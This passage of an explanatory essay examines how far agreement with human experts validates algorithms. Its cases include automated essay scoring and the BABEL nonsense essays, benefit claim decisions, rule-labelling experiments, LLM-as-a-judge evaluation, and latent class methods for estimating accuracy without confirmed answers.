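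In newer studies, agreement between language models and human markers varies with the model and task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found that measures of this agreement mostly ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. Many of these models would therefore fail the 0.70 threshold even without a check for differences between groups. School systems still evaluate scoring programs in much the same way. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study*, on the state's school tests, includes exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures.

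### Nonsense that earned top marks

Perelman wanted to know whether an essay needs to mean anything to get a high score. In 2014 he and three undergraduates took only four weeks to build the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays contains the statement that "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Its essays received high scores from all four scoring programs the team could access.

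In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 of the essays to ETS's GRE practice site. All of them scored between 4 and 6 on the six-point scale, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman had made the longest ones by interleaving paragraphs from two nonsense essays.

No agreement study on real essays, however large, would have found this, because nobody writes such essays in an exam. Students who use long words correctly and write at length in the time allowed tend to be better writers. The features e-rater measures therefore correlate with quality in the test data, so a program can match human markers closely by measuring only those features.

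ETS responded in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated 106,239 essays with Perelman's program, BABEL, and confirmed that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, but still much higher than the essays deserved. The researchers then trained a detector on e-rater's own features. It made no mistakes in separating BABEL essays from genuine ones on 41,260 test essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than 100, and human markers had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

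Cahill and colleagues also point out that in tests such as the GRE and TOEFL, human markers review an essay when e-rater's score is far from the human score, and ETS then typically discards e-rater's score. BABEL essays would therefore probably fail in those tests even without the detector. An institution that used e-rater without human markers would not have this protection.

Perelman answered that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since no student could run his generator in an exam room. The worry is that students can learn the same tricks, such as padding their essays and using memorised rare words, which a detector for complete nonsense would not catch.

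The evidence on ordinary tricks is mixed. In a 2014 ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80–90% of the essays. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. In a 2001 study, writing experts and other specialists tried to mislead e-rater. They found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and repeating the same paragraphs could work at that time.

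The BABEL essays prove that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text, but they don't show how many points a typical student could gain by padding. The gap for mainland China is more relevant to that question, if coaching caused it.

### Matching experts through features that accompany quality

Perelman compares e-rater's features to a private library. Someone who owns many books has probably read a lot, but interior decorators can also buy books by the foot. Anyone who judged how much people had read by their shelves would usually be right until people found out about the method.

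The benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 claims are invalid, and that 80 of the invalid ones state the rent as a round number because the claimant made it up. Only 45 of the 900 valid claims state a round number. A program that flags every round number would agree with the caseworkers on 80 invalid claims and 855 valid ones, or 93.5% of the total, without ever checking the tenancy agreement, which the caseworkers ask to see.

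Then claimants learn that the program flags round numbers, and only ten of the 100 invalid claims still have one. The program now catches 10% of invalid claims instead of 80%. Its agreement rate falls only to 86.5%, because it still clears most of the valid claims. An office that tracked the average might attribute the drop to an unusual month.

The match can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead the program. If a new landlord with thousands of honest tenants charges exactly £600 a month, the program will start flagging those tenants. In both cases, the feature no longer correlates with what the caseworkers care about.

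Rejecting every program that relies on such features would be too strict. Cahill and colleagues note a natural link between writing well under time pressure and writing a lot. Human experts use indirect signs too, and Goldberg's simple formulas did better than psychologists by weighting a few test scores consistently. But people can notice when a sign no longer means what it used to. Perelman cites readers at Brooklyn College marking placement essays who came across a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. They could see that someone had coached the students. A program that scores each essay separately and gives credit for connecting words would have rewarded these essays.

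An evaluator has to look beyond agreement with experts to learn what a program relies on. RAND's *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* recommends checking whether the program's scores correlate with outcomes they should predict, such as results on other tests of the same skill. It says a program could fail to assess something important, such as the use of evidence, despite high agreement. Comparing the program's reasons with those of human markers would also help, but Hua (2025) writes that little is known about how well they match.

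The most direct check is to change a feature while keeping the quality the same, or to change the quality while keeping the feature the same. An evaluator can pad an essay with empty sentences, or shuffle its paragraphs so that the argument no longer makes sense, and see whether the score changes. The benefits office could take a set of valid claims and round the rents. If the program begins to flag them, the office has learned that round rents can trigger a flag, which 1,000 more ordinary test claims might not have shown.

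## When is expert judgement itself the right standard?

The top marks E-rater gave Perelman's nonsense essays were plainly wrong. We know this because any competent reader can see that the essays mean nothing, and no laboratory test or later outcome is needed to prove it. The strongest case for validating algorithms by their agreement with experts starts from examples like this. For some questions, the considered judgement of qualified people is the best answer key that could exist. If experienced teachers read an essay carefully, apply the same criteria and independently agree that it is well argued, it is hard to say what it would mean for all of them to be wrong.

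Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what radiologists believe, so their judgement isn't itself the right standard in that case. How much an agreement rate shows therefore depends on the kind of question the experts are answering.

### Three kinds of question

Whether a patient has a tumour and whether a claimant has a second income are factual questions. Their answers do not depend on anyone's opinion, even if they are hard to find. For such questions, agreement with experts is only indirect evidence that an algorithm is right, and its value depends on how accurate the experts are and whether the algorithm shares their errors.

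A rule question is about how a rule applies to a case, such as whether a post breaks a platform's policy or whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit. An official has to settle it, but the rule limits what the official may decide. High agreement with officials shows that a program applies the rule as they do, but not that they apply it correctly.

On a judgement question, such as whether an essay is well argued, the assessments of qualified people partly determine the right answer, so agreement with careful, independent experts comes close to correctness. The alternative annotator test, which treats the annotators' collective answer as the truth, is also easiest to defend on these questions. But experts can still make mistakes on them. A marker may skip a page, and the selectors at St George's, who were judging which applicants would make good doctors, were wrong to mark down women.

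| Question | What makes an answer right | What high agreement shows | How all the experts could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a tumour? | The state of the patient's body | The program reads scans as the experts do | The scan does not show the tumour |
| Does this post break the policy? | The facts and the correct reading of the rule | The program applies the rule as the moderators do | They misread the rule |
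| Is this essay well argued? | Largely, what qualified readers would conclude after careful reading | The program is close to right, if the readers were careful and independent | They let something irrelevant sway them |

Many decisions combine questions of fact, judgement and law. To decide a disability claim, an official may have to find out how far someone can walk, judge whether they can do it safely, and work out whether that meets the legal threshold. An evaluator who scores only the final decision cannot tell which part the program gets wrong.

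### Officials corrected on appeal

Benefit appeals show how often officials misapply rules, or at least how often a tribunal thinks they do. According to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026), UK tribunals closed 31,000 social security and child support appeals in those three months. They decided 65% of them at a hearing, and in 60% of those, or about 12,000 cases, they revised the original decision in the claimant's favour. A program that made the same decisions as the officials in all 12,000 cases would have been wrong every time by the tribunals' reckoning, despite agreeing perfectly with the officials.

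These are unusual cases, though. *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) covers a benefit for people with a disability or long-term illness. Tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of the initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Most decisions never reach a hearing. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), reports that since 2013 claimants have typically had to ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. For this benefit, only 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal, and the department conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing.

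The officials' true error rate could be well above 3%, because that figure leaves out everyone who accepted a wrong refusal and everyone whose decision the department corrected itself. Claimants also have little reason to appeal against an award that is too generous. But a tribunal may overturn a decision because it has seen new evidence, in which case the official may have applied the rule correctly to the original file.

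Tribunals make mistakes too. In February 2026, the Upper Tribunal found in *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* that a lower tribunal had acted unfairly by going ahead with a hearing without the appellant, who had asked to take part. The fault lay in how the tribunal reached its decision, so nobody could have found it by comparing the outcome with a program's.

For rule questions, the best reference standard is usually the judgement of whoever has the authority to correct the officials. An office could ask people with tribunal experience to decide a random sample of files and give reasons. This would cost more than using the archive, but it would cover claimants who never appealed.

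### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Evaluators also have to decide what to ask the experts. A developer building a program to detect rule-breaking might ask people whether each item has the features the rule prohibits, then apply the rule automatically. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether an item breaks the rule.

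They wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. A dog, for example, was unsuitable for an apartment if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed different people the same items under different conditions:

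- In the descriptive condition, people did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then identified the features that justified their answer.

Each rule had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people judged each item in each condition. Under all four rules, people who judged only the features found more violations, although the two methods should logically have found the same share. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

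The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the contentious meals, where people had disagreed substantially about the features. It was significant for only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than chance could produce at the researchers' 5% significance threshold, although the average gap for comments was still significant.

Part of the gap could arise because errors on individual features add up. Someone who mistakenly reports each of the three features 5% of the time will report at least one of them 14% of the time, and one is enough to break the rule. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Differences in what people knew about the setting don't fully explain the gap either. A third group judged the features after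 learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, and their answers still differed from those of people applying the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they apply a rule. Wrongly accusing someone of breaking a dress code might do more harm than wrongly describing their skirt as short. This explanation fits the direction of the gap, but the experiment did not test it directly.

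The difference also appeared in models trained on the labels. Those trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting people's judgements about the rule and more likely to report violations that people did not see. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20–40% of the training labels were corrupted or 50–95% of the training data was removed.

The question experts are asked changes what an agreement rate measures. Suppose moderators are asked whether each of 100 posts contains obscene language, and they say yes to 40. Asked whether each post breaks a rule against obscene language, they say yes to only 25 of those 40. A program that flags all 40 agrees with the first set of answers 100% of the time and with the second set 85% of the time.

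The gaps may be larger or smaller among real officials. The participants were not experts, the rules were made up, and the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, which probably produced more borderline cases than an ordinary sample would. Balagopalan and colleagues also leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. But if a program will judge violations, the people who check it should judge violations too, and whoever publishes the agreement rate should also publish the question those people were asked.

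### Cases with more than one acceptable answer

Even a well-worded question can have several reasonable answers. A comment might be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another, so a careful rater could accept either "toxic" or "not toxic". Evaluators usually make raters choose one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing a single choice can distort the comparison between people and LLM judges.

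Suppose a person and an LLM judge both rate "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable answers. If the person picks "not toxic" when forced to choose and the judge picks "toxic", they will disagree every time, even though they rate the answers the same way. Conversely, a person who accepts only "not toxic" will always agree with a judge that accepts both answers but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, even though their ratings differ.

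A forced choice also hides how many people would accept the other answer. Let f be the share of raters who choose "toxic", and let β be the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would have accepted "toxic" as well. The share who find "toxic" reasonable is then

f + β(1 − f)

If 20% of raters choose "toxic", this share could take very different values.

| β | Raters who choose "toxic" | Raters who find "toxic" reasonable |
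|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |

A platform that hides comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label should hide this one only if β is 0.5. The forced answers are the same in all three rows, so the platform cannot use them to decide whether to hide the comment.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. For each answer, the evaluator compares the share of people who accept it with how often the judge accepts it, and squares the difference. If 60% of people accept "toxic" and the judge accepts it in 50% of its repeated ratings, the squared error for that answer is 0.1² = 0.01. The best judge is the one with the lowest average error.

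The researchers compared this method with the usual agreement measures on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. Judges chosen by the usual measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier draft that used eight models, describes scoring the judges on two uses, deciding which content to suppress and estimating how common a property is.

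One task in the draft was rating whether summaries were fluent. The judges' estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so they resolved doubtful cases very differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Both models are long out of date, but newer judges could differ in the same way.

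The experiment's main weakness is that nobody had asked the human raters which answers they found reasonable. The researchers had only the raters' forced choices, so they simulated a range of values of β for the humans. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best ordinary measure did nearly as well as the new method. The 31% figure therefore shows how bad the usual approach can be, and the typical loss could be much smaller.

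The easiest remedy is to write better questions. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, or "tie" when raters are comparing two answers, and telling raters when to use it. An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can take a small part of it, ask raters for both a forced choice and every answer they consider reasonable, and estimate β from those pairs. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information. Selecting every reasonable answer may take raters more effort, which would make the labels more expensive.

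### Disagreement as noise and as information

The usual practice of averaging ratings or taking a majority vote treats disagreement as noise. This is often sensible for factual questions. If three radiologists disagree about a tumour, at least one is wrong, and combining their readings will remove some individual errors. It also makes sense where people have a right to consistent treatment, since a claimant's income should not depend on which caseworker handles the claim.

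The other view is that disagreement can contain information worth keeping. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) draws on work by the linguist Barbara Plank, who argues that people may label an item differently because it is ambiguous, because they come from different cultures, or because several answers are correct. A majority vote discards this information. If six out of ten markers pass an essay, recording only "pass" makes it look the same as an essay that all ten would pass.

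Asking the same experts again helps to distinguish noise from a difference in standards. Suppose ten markers split evenly over whether an essay should pass. If half of them change their minds a month later, the split is mostly noise. If the same five pass it both times, they are probably applying a different standard from the other five, and averaging the marks would hide a choice that the examiners should make openly. However, consistency does not prove that a standard is legitimate.

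Even if an office must reach one decision on each claim, it can keep the experts' disagreement in its evaluation data. It can then report the program's results separately for unanimous and disputed claims, or use statistical models that allow for uncertain labels. Discarding the uncertainty can cause problems for decades. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom data set whose makers took their labels from a field guide and classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That rule is sensible for foragers, but the data set no longer shows which mushrooms are known to be poisonous. A program can therefore score well by confidently classifying a species as poisonous when the experts were unsure.

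Machine-learning researchers often call a reference standard the "ground truth". Högberg and colleagues object to treating the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that neutrally records what is there. People choose which cases to include, what equipment to use, which categories to offer, and who assigns the labels. Högberg and colleagues want developers to report these choices, explain how others could have changed the results, and, where possible, build more than one reference set and compare the scores. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months working with AI teams, takes a similar view in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argues that describing how people make these data sets would make algorithms more accountable.

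The choice of categories alone can greatly affect accuracy. One group trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged these into five broader types and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Högberg and colleagues point out that neither set of categories is right in itself. Mission planners choosing a landing site have to decide whether they need the finer distinctions.

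Högberg and colleagues answer the possible objection that the best data sets simply record natural facts by pointing out that different choices would have produced different data. That is true, but it does not show that the facts themselves depend on those choices. In another of their examples, researchers counted a crater on Mars as fresh only if they had images from before and after it appeared, so they probably labelled some fresh craters as not fresh. That is a mistake only because a crater's age does not depend on whether anyone photographed it. Reporting how people made the labels is worthwhile for every kind of question, but for factual questions it should help evaluators find and correct such errors.

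### Three practical defences of agreement

Organisations also have practical reasons to check agreement, even when expert judgement is not what makes an answer right. The best reason is to catch serious failures early. If a program agrees with caseworkers on only half of all claims, the chance that it will match them on at least 40 of 50 randomly chosen claims is less than 1 in 80,000. An office can therefore detect a serious mistake, such as a developer mixing up two columns of data, by checking only 50 claims.

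Low agreement with experts is a reason to investigate, but it does not always mean the program has failed. MAI-DxO, for example, often disagreed with physicians and was usually right when it did. High agreement on 50 claims is even less conclusive, because the sample may not include any rare claims.

For rule and judgement questions, supporters also have a serious argument that agreement keeps authority with accountable people. Officials and doctors have to answer for their decisions, and if a legislature gives caseworkers discretion, using a program that departs from their judgement in effect changes policy without permission. But authority depends on who can question, overrule and explain a decision, and an agreement rate measures none of these. For example, St George's program matched the selectors very closely, and then replaced them in the first stage of selection.

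Balagopalan and colleagues note that many administrative bodies give reasons for a decision only when somebody challenges it. A program that flags round-number rents might match the caseworkers on most claims, but the office could not justify a decision to a tribunal by saying that the rent was a round number. And where a tribunal has the final say about what a rule means, a program that follows the caseworkers against the tribunal applies the rule incorrectly.

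The last argument for using expert judgement as the standard is continuity. People plan around how an office has treated them and others like them, so installing a new program should not by itself change who gets a benefit. High agreement with past decisions is direct evidence of continuity, as long as the labels record actual decisions. If they record only whether certain features were present, the program may match them well and still be harsher than the officials it replaces, as happened in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues.

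Continuity also matters less when the old practice was bad or the reasons for it no longer apply. Högberg and colleagues warn that reusing existing labels may only reproduce what experts already do. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades to test image software. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were limited. Programs trained on MNIST still cannot read the full-size images, so users have to shrink new scans to fit. The problem is more serious for a benefits office when a tribunal corrects the office's reading of a rule. Every past decision that relied on the old reading is then a wrong label, and a program that still agrees with those decisions needs retraining.

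## Can accuracy be estimated when no one has the right answers?

An office may have thousands of decisions on a question of fact, such as whether a claimant has a second income, but hardly any confirmed answers. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly to evaluate medical tests, and can sometimes estimate accuracy from the decisions alone. Their estimates are far more precise than the limits that the raw agreement rate sets on accuracy, but they depend on assumptions about how the algorithm's mistakes relate to the experts'.

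### When the expert's accuracy is known

Suppose an audit found that the benefits office's caseworkers are right on 80% of claims, and do equally well on valid and invalid ones. If the program's errors are independent of theirs, we can take the earlier formula for independent errors, A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), and solve it for the program's accuracy:

a = (A + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

A program that agrees with the caseworkers on 74% of claims would then be right on (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / (1.60 − 1) = 90% of them, so it would be more accurate than the caseworkers.

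If the agreement rate is 90%, the same calculation gives an impossible accuracy of 117%. Even a perfect program would agree with these caseworkers only 80% of the time, so a rate well above 80% means that an assumption is false. The caseworkers may be more accurate than the audit suggested, or the program may make the same mistakes they do. A plausible answer doesn't prove that the assumptions are true. If the program's errors can be related to the caseworkers' errors in any way, an agreement rate of 74% is compatible with any accuracy from 54% to 94%.

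Small mistakes in the audit also matter. If the caseworkers are really right 75% of the time, the estimate for the first program rises from 90% to 98%, and if they are right 85% of the time it falls to 84%.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Experts are rarely equally good at recognizing positive and negative cases. For claims, sensitivity is the share of invalid claims that an expert or program flags, and specificity is the share of valid claims that it clears. An evaluator who knows both figures for the expert can estimate both for the program, using formulas that Gart and Buck published in 1966 and Staquet and colleagues published in another form in 1981.

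In the earlier table, the expert and the program each flagged 100 of 1,000 claims, including 60 that both flagged. Suppose the expert has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 98%.

1. If I is the number of invalid claims, the expert's 100 flags consist of 0.82 × I correct ones and 0.02 × (1,000 − I) false alarms. Solving for I gives 100 invalid claims.
2. Let x be the number of invalid claims that the program flags. The other 100 − x of its flags are false alarms.
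3. If the errors are independent, the expert also flags 82% of those x invalid claims and 2% of the false alarms. These add up to the 60 shared flags, so 0.82x + 0.02(100 − x) = 60, and x = 72.5.

The program's sensitivity is therefore 72.5%, although it found only 60% of the claims the expert flagged. Its specificity is 96.9%, compared with 95.6% when measured against the expert's decisions.

The third step assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a claim is valid, knowing the program's decision doesn't help us predict the expert's.

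The correction can change a test's apparent accuracy considerably. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a study that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsies, which also miss disease. The test's sensitivity was 65% against the biopsies and 89% after correction. For two devices that detect tooth decay, however, the same correction gave sensitivities of 104% and 109%. Results above 100% can come from dependence between the tests, but in the paper's simulations independent tests also produced them when the condition was very rare or very common. When the tests were dependent, the correction generally gave wrong answers.

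Evaluators of language models use a related correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an LLM judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If this judge accepts 66% of a model's answers, the share that is actually correct is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the judge's two rates from a smaller set of answers with known labels, so the quality of the correction depends on the quality of those labels.

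*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when such corrections mislead. One problem is that they magnify random error. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judge above has a J of 0.6, so a random error of three points in the raw score becomes five points in the corrected estimate.

A correction can also favour the less accurate model if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of one model's wrong answers but 50% of another's, because the second model writes more persuasively. The first model is right 70% of the time and the second 65%. If an evaluator corrects both scores with the first model's rates, the estimated accuracy is 70% for the first model and 77% for the second.

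### Treating the truth as unobserved

An office that has never audited its caseworkers cannot use these formulas. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes correcting for known error rates from identifying unknown ones, which takes more data and stronger assumptions. Latent class models estimate each rater's unknown error rates together with the true answer, which they treat as an unobserved variable.

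The standard procedure comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. One of their examples was a group of anaesthetists who had rated patients' fitness for surgery. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe a version for yes/no questions, which in the benefits office would work as follows:

1. Give each claim a provisional probability of being invalid, equal to the share of raters who flagged it.
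2. Treat these probabilities as correct and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with the overall share of invalid claims. A claim with a probability of two thirds counts as two thirds of an invalid claim and one third of a valid one.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each claim's probability with Bayes' theorem. Raters who appear more accurate now have more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

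The algorithm under evaluation can be one of the raters. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) applied the same equations to a set of classifiers, without any human raters.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives an example with real data. Three experienced readers independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The table compares the latent class estimates with estimates that treat the majority vote as the truth.

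| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases missed, by majority vote | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Share of cases missed, latent class model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarm rate, by majority vote | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarm rate, latent class model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The majority vote makes the readers look better at finding the condition, partly because each reader's own vote helps to decide the "truth". It also ignores who cast the votes. It counts a man as healthy if only one reader flagged him, but by the model's estimates, his chance of having the condition is about 27% if that was reader 1 and about 6% if it was reader 2.

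These estimates are imprecise despite the large sample, because only about 5% of the men had thickening. The standard errors of the miss rates are between 11 and 17 percentage points. Nobody knew which men had thickening, so Walter and Irwig could not check the model's estimates.

### How many raters are enough

With two raters and one group of cases, there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of positive cases. The data are a two-by-two table with only three free frequencies, because the four cells must add up to the total. Many combinations of the five values therefore fit the table perfectly. In the benefits example, the same table is consistent with a program sensitivity of 72.5% if the expert has the error rates assumed above, 60% if the expert is perfect, and 100% if the program is perfect and the expert made all the mistakes.

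With R raters there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2ᴿ − 1 free frequencies, so adding raters soon closes the gap.

| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 9 | 15 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last row is Hui and Walter's 1980 design. Suppose two benefits offices use the same program and have equally accurate caseworkers, but a much larger share of claims is invalid at one office than at the other. The second office adds three free frequencies and only one unknown, its own share of invalid claims. If both offices had the same share, the second office's table would repeat the first's. The design also fails if error rates differ between the offices, for instance because one receives harder claims.

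Even with enough data, the evaluator has to assume that raters usually do better than chance. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build a weak form of this assumption into their software. The assumption also helps avoid a fault of the original procedure, which often estimates a rater's error rate as exactly 0% or 100%.

The Hui–Walter design can give wrong estimates even when there are as many frequencies as unknowns. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested it on census records with known answers. Two classifiers predicted who earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the two populations. The estimated shares of high earners were right or nearly right, but the 95% intervals for the classifiers' error rates all missed the true values. An evaluator without the answers would have had no obvious reason to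 doubt those intervals.

### Raters who err together

Latent class models most often fail because raters tend to make mistakes on the same cases, a problem called conditional dependence. The standard model assumes that they do not, so their agreement counts as evidence that they are right.

Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 claims are invalid, but 40 of those involve savings that no caseworker can detect. Three caseworkers each independently catch 90% of the other 60 and never flag a valid claim. The true sensitivity of each is 54%. But their decisions would look the same if only those 60 claims were invalid, so the model would estimate their sensitivity at 90%.

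Suppose the office added a perfect program that flags all 100 invalid claims. Only the program would flag 40 of them, and the model would classify those 40 as valid and count them as false alarms. It would estimate the program's specificity at 900/940, or 95.7%, when it is really 100%. The office could test the model's fit, because four raters give more free frequencies than unknowns, but the model would fit perfectly despite this error.

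Walter and Irwig warn of the same problem in their X-ray study. Reader 2 appeared the least accurate, but readers 1 and 3 may have shared mistakes that reader 2 did not make.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) measured how much the wrong assumption can distort results. They simulated 500 people, half infected, who each took five tests. One test resembled a laboratory culture, which grows bacteria from a sample, and the other four resembled blood tests. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the culture's errors were independent. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets and counted how often each model's 95% interval contained the true value, which should happen about 95% of the time if the method is sound.

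| What the model assumed | Culture's specificity | Blood tests' sensitivity | Blood tests' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culture is perfect | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| All five tests err independently | 8.3% | 80.4% | 95.4% |
| Blood tests can err together on infected people | 96.9% | 95.5% | 97.8% |

The assumption of independence distorted the estimate for the culture most, even though the culture was the one test whose errors were independent. The model underestimated its specificity, just as it would underestimate the perfect program's. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so for infected people reduced precision very little when the tests were independent. They also conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly treating one test as perfect.

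In the simulation the researchers knew which tests were related, but with real data they would have to guess, and the guess affects the estimates. They reanalysed tests from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated sensitivity of the culture was 60% when they assumed the blood tests could err together only on infected people, 74% when they assumed only on uninfected people, and 67% when they assumed both. The last model fitted best, though only slightly. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods, cites studies in which models with different kinds of dependence all fitted well but gave different estimates of accuracy.

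Panels of LLM judges are especially likely to violate the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors can make nine judges only about as informative as two independent ones. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) combined leading models' ratings of debate responses using a latent class method that assumed independence, and the rankings were identical to those from averaging the scores. A version that allowed for dependence discounted some of the repetition, but it could not add information that none of the judges had.

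### Re-examining only the disagreements

An office that can afford to investigate only some claims might check just the disputed ones, although the Potsdam simulation showed that this misses shared errors. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this method discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference and give a further test, called the resolver, to people whose two results differ.

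The benefits example has 80 disputed claims. If the expert's sensitivity is again 82% and specificity is 98%, and a thorough investigation always finds the truth, investigators would find that about 13 of the 40 claims flagged only by the program are invalid, along with about 23 of the 40 flagged only by the expert. The office would assume, without checking, that the 60 claims flagged by both are invalid. It would then estimate the program's sensitivity at (60 + 13) / (60 + 13 + 23) = 76%, above the true value of 72.5%.

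Most of the difference comes from about five invalid claims that both passed. There are few such claims here because the errors are independent. With a perfect resolver, discrepancy analysis cannot underestimate the program's accuracy, because it counts every agreement as correct.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists usually advise against the method for this reason. Some newer versions also retest a sample of the cases on which the tests agreed, though the review calls for more research on whether this removes enough of the bias. If the resolver is reliable and the sample is random, weighting the retested cases removes the bias in principle. The office could investigate a random fifth of the 860 claims that nobody flagged, or 172 claims, and count each invalid claim it finds as five. But it would expect to find only one, so the estimate would be very uncertain.

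### Uncertain labels in dermatology

If nobody can check the cases, an evaluator can at least find out how much a score depends on uncertain labels. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) did this for AI systems that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered possible for each case. In one case, six dermatologists disagreed about which condition to rank first, and their choices included melanoma and a harmless growth of blood vessels.

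Earlier evaluations combined the rankings into a single best label and treated it as certain. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the labels and scored each system against all of them. In the case with six dermatologists, one system's top three diagnoses included the leading label in only 70% of the versions, while another's included it in all of them.

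At least a quarter of the cases had significantly uncertain labels. Scores against the single best labels were typically too high, and accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions. When the researchers also required the systems to find the second and third most plausible conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the systems changed.

These results show that small differences between such systems may be meaningless, but they do not show how accurate any system is. Stutz and colleagues assumed a range of values for the dermatologists' reliability rather than estimating it, and the systems scored lower when the assumed reliability was lower. Their model also assumes that the dermatologists judge independently, so if all of them misread a condition in the same way, the wrong diagnosis would appear certain.

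### BrainScan

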